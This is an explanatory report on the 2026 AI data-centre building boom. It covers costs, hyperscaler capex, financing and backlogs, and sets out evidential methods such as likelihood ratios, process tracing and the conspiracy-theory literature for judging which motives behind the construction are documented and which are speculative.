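# Why AI developers are building data centres so fast: documented incentives and speculative explanations

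## What is being built, who pays for it and what the computers do

A data centre is a building full of computers that do work for people somewhere else. Companies have run them for decades to host websites, store files and stream films. In the 2020s a small group of technology companies began building far larger ones for artificial intelligence (AI), and by 2026 they were spending at a rate that economists compare with the building of the railways. Explanations for why they are building so much and so fast range from ordinary customer demand to secret plans for surveillance, and any explanation has to be consistent with what the money buys and whose money it is.

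The United States has at least 4,000 data centres, with some 3,000 more under construction or planned, according to Axios' *The data center fight is heating up. Here's how they work*. These range from modest server halls to sites that use as much electricity as a city. The industry therefore usually measures a site's size by the electrical power it needs to run and cool its machines, in megawatts (MW), as VandeHei explains in *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026). A large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW). In the March draft of *Financing the AI Buildout*, the Columbia Business School economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) put existing American capacity at about 50 GW, which averages 12 or 13 MW per site across 4,000 sites. He takes 200 MW as a representative size for a new AI training campus. Hyperion, a project of Facebook's parent company Meta,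 should reach about 2,000 MW.

### Training, experiments and inference

People in the field call processing power "compute" and measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or electrical power. AI developers use compute for three kinds of work.

An AI model is a very long list of numbers. In training, computers run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the model and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. In later stages, the model is given tasks, and the computers adjust the numbers to make good results more likely. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and engineers like to keep the chips close together because they constantly exchange results.

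Inference means running the finished model. When someone types a question into a chatbot or sets an AI program to work on a piece of software, chips in a data centre use the numbers set during training to calculate the answer, a fragment of a word at a time. The cost of inference grows with every request, whereas a training run costs the same however many people use the model. A request also costs more when the model works on it for hours instead of replying in seconds.

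Experiments also use compute. Before a big training run, researchers test different data, model designs and training methods in many smaller runs. Most of the models trained in these tests never reach customers.

Much of the same hardware can do all three jobs, and a company can move chips between them as its needs change. Photographs of a site and its building permit therefore don't show how much of it will serve paying customers and how much will serve research. Location is a weak clue. Training tolerates delay, as Van Nieuwerburgh points out, so a company can put a training site wherever power is cheap and plentiful, while inference often has to be near large populations so that replies arrive quickly.

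### Why AI needs new buildings

Most older data centres cannot house AI equipment without extensive alterations. Operators mount computers in racks, metal cabinets somewhat taller than a person. A rack of ordinary processors often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, and moving air could cool it. AI runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). One current rack of 72 GPUs from the chip designer Nvidia draws roughly 142 kilowatts, according to the September version of *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Air cannot carry that much heat away, so operators increasingly pipe liquid directly to the chips.

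At a 200 MW campus, about 167 MW powers the computers and the rest goes to cooling and other overheads. That is enough for about 1,170 of these racks, or about 84,000 GPUs. Running continuously, the campus would use as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households. It needs its own substations and high-voltage lines, and getting permits and a grid connection can take several years. In many places, electricity now limits construction more than land does.

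### Who decides to build and who pays

Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle own very large numbers of data centres, and the industry calls them hyperscalers. Most of them rent computing power to other businesses, which is called cloud computing, but Meta has built mainly for its own services. The frontier developers, which train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. Google and Meta are in both groups, so they can decide by themselves to build a data centre and use it for their own work.

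OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing capacity. As of March 2026 neither had a public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh judged that they could not have supported financing on this scale alone. They sign contracts with hyperscalers, which can borrow cheaply, and so in effect benefit from the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. Specialist cloud firms known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, also rent out AI chips. Nvidia designs most of those chips, though Google also designs its own.

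Other companies involved in data centres have no AI products. Property developers and infrastructure funds buy land, arrange power, put up the building and lease it out. They borrow from banks and from private credit funds, which are investment funds that make loans directly.

A project often begins when a hyperscaler forecasts what it and its customers will need, or when a frontier developer signs a contract for several years of capacity. The hyperscaler then either builds on its own account or signs a long lease with a property developer. If it leases, the property developer shows the lease to lenders, borrows most of the construction cost and repays it from the rent. The tenant usually buys the chips. The company that decides to build may therefore supply only a small part of the money for the building, but its promise to pay rent persuades others to supply the rest. Meta, for example,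 began as the sole owner of Hyperion, then sold 80 per cent of the equity to outside investors and will lease the site. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers' extra computing needs would require about $2.9 trillion of investment over 2025–2028, more than half of it from outside capital.

### What one campus costs

For a 200 MW training campus Van Nieuwerburgh arrives at about $8.2 billion. Multiplying by five gives the cost of a gigawatt.

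| | 200 MW campus | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion |
| Data centre facility | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion |

The facility costs about $11 million per megawatt. For the computing equipment, the March draft assumed that GPUs for training would take up about 70 per cent of the capacity, at $40 million per megawatt; the cost would change with the mix of machines. Google's accounts offer a rough check on the table's split of two-thirds to one-third. In the third quarter of 2026, Google spent about 65 per cent of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking and 35 per cent on data centres, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Google generally expects servers and networking equipment to last six years, and data centres between seven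 and forty. Most of the money therefore goes on the equipment that wears out or becomes outdated soonest, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying it.

The announced investment in Hyperion is around $30 billion for about 2 GW, or about $15 billion per gigawatt, far below the full $41 billion per gigawatt. At the rates in the table, the buildings and power alone would cost about $26 billion, so the announced sum probably leaves out most of the chips.

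### How much the companies spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The five hyperscalers' combined capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Van Nieuwerburgh cited projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash their businesses generate.

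By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The forecasts they gave investors rose sharply during the year and then settled.

| 2026 capex guidance, $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
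| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The companies expect to spend more again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars likely.

Published totals often disagree, usually because people count different things. Only some add Oracle to the four companies in the table. Some include finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Amazon's forecast of $220 billion covers only cash spending, but Fitzgerald counts its finance leases in the quarterly figure. Ordinary leases may never appear as capex, so most of the cost of a site like Hyperion stays out of Meta's total even though Meta will occupy it. Financial years also differ, with Microsoft's ending in June and Oracle's in May.

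Not all capital spending goes on AI. In August 2026 VandeHei reported that the five hyperscalers would spend more than $750 billion that year, about 75 per cent of it intended for AI infrastructure. Amazon's total also includes its retail business; its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

News reports also cite two kinds of figure that are not comparable with annual capex. The first is the total of a company's purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for future capacity. Google's parent company Alphabet had $924 billion of these at the end of September 2026, spread over many years. Adding them to capex counts the same dollars twice, at signing and again at payment. The second is the US Census Bureau's figure for data centre construction, which reached an annual pace of $85 billion, up 73 per cent in a year, according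 to Downing's *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (2026). This figure covers only buildings in the United States and omits the servers and racks inside them. The research group Epoch AI gets closer to a full American total by adding the rise in computer spending above its earlier trend and an estimate for networking equipment.

### Comparison with railways and telecoms

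Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of American investment in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. On the same measure, he puts railways at 2.24 per cent for 1870–1890 and telecoms and optical fibre at 1.10 per cent for 1996–2003, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP* (2026). The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, gives a similar figure of 2 to 3 per cent for the railway boom of the 1870s.

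The comparison is only rough. Van Nieuwerburgh has said that he assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. His AI figure includes computing equipment, which makes up two-thirds of the cost of a campus. Without it, the buildings and power supply would come to about 1.2 per cent of GDP a year, roughly half the railway figure. His estimates have also changed. In March he put AI at 2.8 per cent, railways at 2.4 and telecoms at 0.8.

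A larger difference is that most of the AI campuses have yet to be built. The five hyperscalers' capex in 2025 equalled roughly 1.3 per cent of American GDP, though they spent part of it abroad or on things other than AI. That already exceeds the telecoms boom as Van Nieuwerburgh measures it. Whether the AI boom will outgrow the railways depends on investment that nobody has yet made. Economic growth matters much less to the result. 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, a Chinese-language report on an interview with Van Nieuwerburgh, gives his calculation that even real growth of 4 per cent a year would only lower AI investment's share of GDP to about 3 per cent.

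### Announced, planned and operating capacity

In March 2026 roughly 50 GW was already installed, and American developers had another 36 GW under construction and plans for as much as 200 GW more by 2032. In September Van Nieuwerburgh modelled the outcome of a still longer list of projects. He projected that about 183 GW would enter service between 2025 and 2032 and a further 117 GW after that, while 227 GW, or 43 per cent of the total, would never be completed. The capacity under construction in March was only about a fifth of what he expects to enter service by 2032, so his $10.3 trillion figure depends mainly on sites where work had not begun.

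Announcements exceed construction partly because announcing a project requires little commitment. In Texas, requests for grid connections are more than five times the state's existing electricity supply, but some applicants are considering several sites and may build on only one, according to EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026). The 35% estimate covers thousands of planned American facilities. Some of the largest proposals still lack a source of electricity.

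Even projects close to their due date are delayed. In June 2026 only half of the American capacity due that year was under construction, according to data from the investment bank Jefferies cited in *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews. Such delays directly affect the hyperscalers. Microsoft, for example, cut its 2026 spending guidance by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. A company can therefore spend less than forecast even if it wants as much capacity as before.

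Cancellations doubled in the third quarter of 2026, halting an estimated $64 billion of planned investment, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). At $41 billion per gigawatt, that is about 1.6 GW, but it could be nearer 5 GW if the developers' budgets left out the chips. Either amount is small beside the 36 GW under construction in March, and Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that new starts are still climbing despite delays, cancellations and local bans.

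### The motives that people have proposed

Executives most often point to customers who want more computing power than the cloud companies can supply. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, has also called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity", in remarks to investors that Fitzgerald quotes. Many people in AI research believe that more compute will keep producing more capable and more valuable models. Others think each company builds because its rivals are building and it fears being left behind. Some explanations are financial: investors reward growth, lenders look for large borrowers, and chip makers invest in the companies that buy their chips. Subsidies and governments' wish to stay ahead of China may also encourage construction. Some people reject all of these explanations as cover stories and believe the data centres are really for mass surveillance or controlling the population.

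## How to establish a company's motive

Most of these explanations start from something true. Cloud companies have customers, states offer tax breaks, and a data centre could analyse footage from many cameras. But none of these facts shows by itself why a company decided to build a data centre.

### Reason, incentive, motive and effect

A stated reason is the purpose executives give in public. An incentive is anything that would make a decision advantageous, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motive is a consideration that influenced the people who made the decision. An effect is any result of the decision, including results nobody wanted.

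Suppose a state exempts servers from sales tax and a company then builds a data centre there. The exemption is an incentive. We can test whether it was also a motive by asking what the company would have done without it. If the company had already chosen the site for its power supply, it would have built there anyway, and the exemption only saved it money. The governor may still credit the tax break for the project, and the company has little reason to disagree in public. The test fails when a company has two motives that would each have been enough alone, because removing either one would not change its decision.

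Incentives are a better guide to motive than effects are, because an action can have effects that the actor does not want. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the example of someone who urgently wants to buy a house and, by entering the market, tends to raise house prices. Data centres can likewise raise electricity prices, which their owners also have to pay.

People make a similar mistake when they infer a building's purpose from what it could do. AI chips can do many kinds of work, so almost any large AI data centre could help a government with surveillance, but that doesn't mean anyone built it for that purpose. A company that builds for ordinary customers may also later sell capacity to a police force, so an innocent motive doesn't guarantee how the owner will use the building.

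Companies often have several motives at once, because many people have to agree before a company spends billions, and they can agree for different reasons. A research chief may want bigger training runs, a sales chief may want more capacity to rent out, and the finance chief may approve because the same chips can do both jobs. They may also disagree. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, was alarmed at how far the company had fallen behind Google in machine learning. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, recalled in 2025 that Bill Gates, then still on the board, had warned him that he would burn the money. "Microsoft's motive" is shorthand for the considerations that prevailed in that discussion.

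Evidence for one motive is not automatically evidence against another. Microsoft, for example, could be building data centres both because it fears Google and because it has customers waiting. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011), a guide to how political scientists test explanations of particular events, treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive. In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorsed Sherry Zaks's broader scheme, in which rival explanations can also be true together.

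### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about a company deserves more weight when its author would face serious consequences for a falsehood, and when the author was not addressing the public. In a rough ranking of the main sources by these criteria, securities filings come first and advertising last.

In the United States, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify its annual and quarterly reports. Investors can sue over important false statements, and knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. Filings are therefore the best source for what a company has spent, borrowed and promised to pay. They are less useful on motive, because lawyers draft them defensively. For example, Meta warned in its annual report for 2023 that it could not assure investors that AI would benefit its business. Because this warning helps protect Meta from lawsuits, it is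 not evidence that Meta's leaders expected AI to disappoint.

Court cases produce sworn testimony, where lying is perjury, and internal documents that their authors never meant to publish. The American government's antitrust case against Google produced both. Nadella testified in October 2023 that Microsoft was happy to pay for the servers that AI needs, and that he worried more about access to data. The case also revealed a June 2019 email in which Scott told Nadella and Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. He wrote it weeks before the OpenAI investment, to people with a say in the decision. Such an email can be better evidence of motive than any filing. But lawyers choose exhibits to win cases, and a striking email may come from a long exchange in which others disagreed.

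Contracts come next, because they commit a company to spending money, and their terms can reveal worries that executives don't mention. In October 2025, Meta announced that the first lease for its Hyperion campus would run for only four years, with options to extend. This suggests that Meta wanted a way out if its needs changed. But short leases can also keep liabilities off a company's balance sheet, so a company may have more than one motive for even a specific clause.

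Spending shows that a company is serious about the scale of its plans. Google spends more of its infrastructure money on short-lived computing equipment than on buildings, which would make little sense if it were mainly speculating in land. But this spending fits equally well with responding to customers, trying to train better models or keeping up with rivals.

On quarterly earnings calls, executives answer questions from financial analysts. Securities fraud laws apply to what they say, but American law gives forecasts considerable protection if they come with suitable warnings. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told analysts that under-investing in AI was a far greater risk than over-investing. That judgement would be hard to prove false in court, and he was speaking to people who wanted him to justify the cost.

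Interviews usually carry less legal risk, and the speaker can often choose a friendly host. Admissions are therefore stronger evidence than boasts. In November 2025 Nadella said on a podcast that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. This was awkward to admit, though a shortage also suggests strong demand for what Microsoft sells.

Advertising is the weakest evidence of a company's motive. Meta has run television adverts set in Altoona, Iowa, that present its data centre there as a source of local jobs. The jobs may be real, but they are an effect of the project and are unlikely to be the reason Meta buys billions of dollars' worth of chips.

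### Weighing evidence with likelihood ratios

Even a completely reliable fact is useless for choosing between two explanations if both predict it equally well. Probability theory offers a way to measure how much a fact helps. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The rule for using it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

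The prior odds are the odds on the first explanation before anyone considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A ratio above 1 favours the first explanation, one below 1 favours the second, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

This example uses invented figures to show how to test whether a data centre's appearance is evidence of a secret purpose rather than an ordinary commercial one. Suppose the prior odds on a secret purpose are 1 to 1,000, and the site turns out to be vast and windowless. Commercial operators build this way because computers don't need daylight, windows let in heat and make break-ins easier, and tens of thousands of chips take up a lot of room. If 95 per cent of both commercial and secret sites would look like this, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds are still 1 to 1,000.

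Secrecy during planning might be slightly stronger evidence of a secret purpose. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, to hide their plans from competitors and from landowners who would raise their prices. If 60 per cent of commercial developers and 90 per cent of developers with a secret purpose did this, the ratio would be 1.5, and the odds would rise to 1.5 to 1,000.

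Suppose someone finds an authentic contract that reserves most of the site for an intelligence agency. Outsiders would rarely see such a document even if the purpose were secret, perhaps in 5 per cent of cases. If they would see one in only 0.01 per cent of cases where the purpose was commercial, the likelihood ratio is 500. This raises the odds of a secret purpose from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 2, or a probability of one in three. Evidence that is improbable under an explanation can still support it strongly if it is far more improbable under the alternative.

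Anyone who multiplies several ratios has to check that each fact adds new evidence. Fences, guards, cameras and missing signs may all follow from a single decision to protect expensive equipment. Someone who found ten such features and gave each a ratio of 1.5 would multiply the odds by almost 58, even though the features may amount to only one piece of evidence.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

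Historians and political scientists can rarely put a number on such probabilities. Many of them instead sort evidence by how it would strengthen or weaken an explanation, and Collier illustrates their tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". A racehorse has vanished, and its trainer, John Straker, has been found dead with a shattered skull. Suspicion falls on Fitzroy Simpson, who had been lurking around the stable.

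An explanation must pass a hoop test to stay in contention, but passing does not prove it. On the night of the disappearance, somebody drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in a dish of curried mutton. Only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for the curry, so Simpson fails the test and Holmes can rule him out. Simpson had passed another hoop test because he had a possible murder weapon, which kept him under suspicion but did not show that he had used it.

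A smoking-gun test is nearly the reverse. Someone standing over a body with a smoking gun is very probably the killer, but most killers leave before anyone finds them, so the lack of a gun proves little. Straker was carrying an unusual surgical knife when the horse kicked and killed him. If no trainer would innocently carry such a knife at night, it confirms that he meant to injure the horse. If the knife was merely odd, it is only a weak clue, which Collier calls a straw in the wind. Deciding which test applies takes background knowledge, because practices that look suspicious to outsiders may be routine in an industry.

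Failing a hoop test gives a likelihood ratio close to zero, and passing a smoking-gun test gives a very large one. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, notes that the tests draw informally on this kind of reasoning. In his addendum, Collier recommends later work that treats the tests as matters of degree.

If a company is building because customers are waiting, its new machines should fill with work soon after they start up. An explanation based on demand has to pass this hoop test, and it would be doubtful if the company kept ordering more machines while whole halls stood idle. Busy machines would not prove the explanation, since the company's own researchers might be using them. Scott's email is close to a smoking gun for the claim that rivalry with Google was one motive for the 2019 investment, but it is much weaker evidence about what Microsoft builds in 2026. The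 claim about 2019 could have been true even if the email had never come out, because most internal email stays private.

### When a hidden explanation deserves belief

Some explanations allege that the real motive is secret, and philosophers disagree about how to treat them. Popper criticised what he called "the conspiracy theory of society", the idea that explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted and planned it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he accepted that conspiracies happen but thought few of them succeed, because things seldom turn out exactly as anyone intended. He thought social science should explain the consequences that nobody foresaw. For example, local electricity bills can rise, or transformers can run short worldwide, without anyone having planned it.

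Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, replies that Popper refuted a view hardly anybody holds, namely that every event results from a plot. Some events do, and even a failed plot, such as Watergate, can explain a great deal. Pigden defines a conspiracy as a group's secret plan to influence events, partly by covert action, and history is full of conspiracies in this sense. He thinks it is silly to reject a theory just because it alleges a conspiracy. A critic needs a specific reason, such as that the supposed plotters did not know each other or lacked the resources.

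In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) tries to explain what goes wrong in bad conspiracy theories. Their proponents often start from what he calls errant data, details that the official account leaves unexplained or seems to contradict. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, for example, some writers asked why the bomber, Timothy McVeigh, had fled in a car without licence plates. A theory that he was a dupe of federal agents could explain both this and the bombing, so it looked stronger than the official account. Keeley answers that even the best theory should not fit all the available data, because some of the data are false.

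When powerful people really are hiding something, as Richard Nixon was, an investigator should expect to meet false leads. Keeley therefore thinks critics raise the wrong objection when they complain that no evidence could ever refute a conspiracy theory. But if investigators keep looking and find no convincing proof, anyone who still believes the theory has to suppose that more and more people and institutions are lying or have been fooled. Almost everything that anyone knows about the world comes through such institutions. Keeley argues that at some point the distrust needed to save the theory would destroy the grounds for believing anything else. His argument concerns what people are justified in believing, so an unjustified theory might still be true. He also concedes that no rule can identify the bad theories in advance.

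Dentith (2017), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, objects to any general suspicion of conspiracy theories. Historians also select their evidence, and every explanation leaves some facts out. Governments sometimes rely on secret or doctored evidence, as the British and American governments did before invading Iraq in 2003. Dentith concludes that each theory must be judged on its own evidence, and that how much initial belief it deserves depends on time and place. A claim that the police had planted evidence deserved more initial belief in the 1970s, when the practice was more common. Dentith also doubts that the press always reveals what it learns, since an editor may withhold a story whose consequences look too damaging.

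Much of this disagreement is about the prior odds. Dentith is right that calling something a "conspiracy theory" is no reason to set its prior odds near zero. But judging a theory on its evidence includes considering how many people would have to keep quiet if it were true, and how likely they all are to do so.

### How long a secret can last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offered a formula for this. Let p be the chance that any one conspirator gives the secret away in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If N people know the secret, the chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak in that year, which Grimes calls φ, is therefore:

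φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He then treats φ as the average number of fatal leaks per year and assumes that they occur at random. The probability that the secret is out after t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. To estimate p, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was conducting mass surveillance of internet users. In the Tuskegee study, American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The third scandal concerned unsound forensic evidence from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. He also counted far more people than could have known, including all 30,000 NSA staff, which lowers the estimated chance that any one person leaks.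 The NSA case gave the lowest value of p, 0.00000409, or about one leak a year for every 245,000 people. The FBI case gave a value 60 times as high.

With the lower value, a secret that 100,000 people keep for five years works out as follows:

- (1 − 0.00000409)^100,000 is about 0.664, so φ is about 0.336.
- tφ is 5 × 0.336, or about 1.68.
- L is 1 − e^(−1.68), or about 0.81.

The secret would have a 19 per cent chance of lasting five years. Assuming silence is certain if there is no plot, five years of silence would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 0.19 and would cut the odds of a plot to roughly a fifth of their earlier value. The result depends heavily on how many people know the secret.

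| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years, lower p | Chance of exposure in five years, higher p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

Because φ can never exceed 1, the formula gives even a secret shared by everybody on Earth only a 63 per cent chance of coming out in its first year. Multiplying the yearly chances of silence directly avoids this problem, and gives an 87 per cent chance of exposure instead of 81 for 100,000 people over five years. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed a mathematical error in the original paper about plots whose membership changes over time, but the calculation for a constant number of people still stands.

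A more serious problem is that Grimes fitted the formula only to plots that people had exposed. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the plots that stayed secret, so the sample may make secrets look harder to keep than they are. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his generous head counts more than made up for it. They may not, because nobody knows how many plots are missing from the sample.

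Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported his claim and Congress took an interest, but little changed until Snowden leaked documents. Anyone who tests a theory by asking whether somebody would have talked should also check whether somebody did talk and was ignored.

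Dentith objects that Grimes confuses the size of an organisation with the number of people in it who know the secret. For the theory that NASA faked the moon landings, Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for the agency at its peak. Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough. Thousands of electricians, bankers and suppliers can likewise work on a data centre without learning what its chips will calculate, so their silence is weak evidence about any secret use. The engineers who assign work to the machines are in a much better position to know.

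Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, observes that the argument that somebody would have talked is weak against a small plot, and often against a new one. With the lower value of p, a secret shared by 1,000 people would have only about a 1 per cent chance of coming out within three years. Ross adds that the argument is unlikely to persuade believers, because it does not address the evidence they cite.

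## Customers waiting for computing power

A cloud company with more orders than its computers can handle has an obvious reason to build data centres. Each new one lets it serve customers it is currently turning away, so it can start earning money soon after it opens. Sales and contracts also appear in company accounts, so outsiders can check this motive more easily than most.

### From a request to revenue

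When a programmer asks an AI model to find a bug in some code, a program first splits the question and the code into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A group of chips processes the tokens and then generates the answer. The request takes up part of the chips' memory until the answer is complete. The chips work on many requests at once, and the more they can hold, the less each request costs.

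Software developers usually pay per token, while subscribers pay a monthly fee for a limited amount of use. Large customers, including the frontier AI developers, rent chips directly, either by the hour or under contracts lasting years. If a software developer uses an OpenAI model that runs on Microsoft's machines, OpenAI passes part of the payment on to Microsoft as rent, and both companies count that part as revenue.

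Providers can't save unused chip time for later, so when every chip is busy they have to answer more slowly, limit each customer's use or refuse new business. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes scarce hardware as a hard limit on both revenue and the number of requests a company can serve. If a data centre is late, a customer with a five-year contract may wait, in which case the cloud company gets its money later. But someone who reaches a usage limit in the middle of a job can switch to a rival within minutes, and the provider loses that sale.

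In the spring of 2026, subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max, Anthropic's paid plans for its AI model Claude, were complaining about usage limits and availability. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power at Colossus, SpaceX's site in Memphis, which reportedly holds more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic said the deal would expand capacity for those subscribers (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*). Musk had called Anthropic a company that "hates Western civilization", so its willingness to rent from his company suggests that it needed chips urgently. The deal also suggests that the shortage was uneven, since SpaceX either had chips to spare or valued Anthropic's rent above its own use of them.

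### Sales and shortages in 2026

Google's cloud revenue grew 63 per cent year on year in the first quarter of 2026 and 82 per cent in the second, as Pichai reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). In the third quarter it grew 103 per cent, to $30.7 billion. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, rose 48 per cent that quarter to about $33.2 billion, according to *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (罗, 2026), a Chinese-language news summary. Microsoft expected slightly faster growth in the next quarter.

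Executives at Alphabet and Microsoft repeatedly said they could have sold more computing power. In February, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, expected Google to be short of supply all year, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*. On 29 April, he told analysts in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that a lack of capacity had held back cloud revenue. The same day, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said she expected her company to stay short of capacity through 2026, according to Gerut (2026) in *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending*. Six months later, she told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

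These speakers all had large budgets to defend, so their companies' profit margins are better evidence than their remarks. If a company built far more than its customers needed, it would be paying for idle machines and its margin would tend to fall. Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 17.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 32.9 per cent a year later. It had reached 36.2 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). This roughly fits the demand explanation, but data centres still under construction barely affect the margin because depreciation doesn't start until they open.

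Some of Google's growth came from outside its data centres. In 2026 the company began selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), for customers to install in their own buildings. These sales contributed meaningfully to third-quarter growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026). Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, described growth without them only as "very, very strong". The division's revenue also includes sales by Wiz, a security company Google bought in March.

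Part of Google's shortage came from its own researchers' demand for computing power. When an analyst asked Pichai in April how he divided scarce capacity, he said he started with what the company needed to develop frontier models, then considered Search, YouTube and cloud customers. Google could have served more customers by giving its researchers less capacity.

### Orders for future capacity

A cloud company's backlog is the value of services that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet delivered. In the autumn of 2025 Microsoft's backlog was $392 billion and Google Cloud's was $155 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). A year later Microsoft's had risen 73 per cent to $677 billion, and Alphabet reported $567.7 billion. The combined backlog of Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon was $2.33 trillion as of August 2026, according to Evans (2026).

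Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than forecasts, but much of this revenue is years away. In April Google expected to deliver just over half of its backlog within 24 months. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, the backlog also includes TPU hardware and a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. Alphabet has also made $924 billion of purchase commitments to suppliers, which exceed its backlog of customer contracts by more than $350 billion. The gap is not necessarily reckless, because Search, YouTube and research will use some of what Alphabet buys.

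Microsoft's backlog barely changed between June and September 2026, and new commercial bookings were 12 per cent lower than a year earlier. Customers may have been growing more cautious, or Microsoft may have had little future capacity left to sell. If customers were more cautious, Azure's growth should slow as Microsoft works through its existing contracts, but it was still accelerating in October.

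### A few very large customers

OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the cloud companies' $2 trillion backlog by May 2026, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, summarised in Telecomlive's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI*. At the start of the year, OpenAI accounted for about $280 billion, or 45 per cent, of Microsoft's backlog, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

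Amazon also depends on OpenAI and Anthropic. Its backlog rose 49 per cent in the first quarter, to $364 billion, and a $100 billion increase in OpenAI's commitment made up more than 80 per cent of the rise. In April Anthropic signed a further $100 billion deal. Including that deal, the two developers made up about half of Amazon's backlog, according to figures Parekh quotes in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*.

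Evans dismisses the worry about concentration, arguing that each cloud company has many different kinds of customers. MZ (2026), a writer who spent nine years at Microsoft signing large Azure contracts, also began by suspecting that two AI developers were too small to drive the growth of such a large business. They are right that a concentrated backlog does not imply equally concentrated sales. A ten-year contract can dominate the backlog on the day it is signed while adding almost nothing to that quarter's revenue. But the cloud companies are putting up the new buildings to serve the backlog. Without OpenAI, Microsoft's backlog grew by 25 per cent in the year to the summer of 2026, according to Tunguz in *Microsoft resells the frontier*. That is healthy growth for a business of this size, but it would justify a much smaller building programme.

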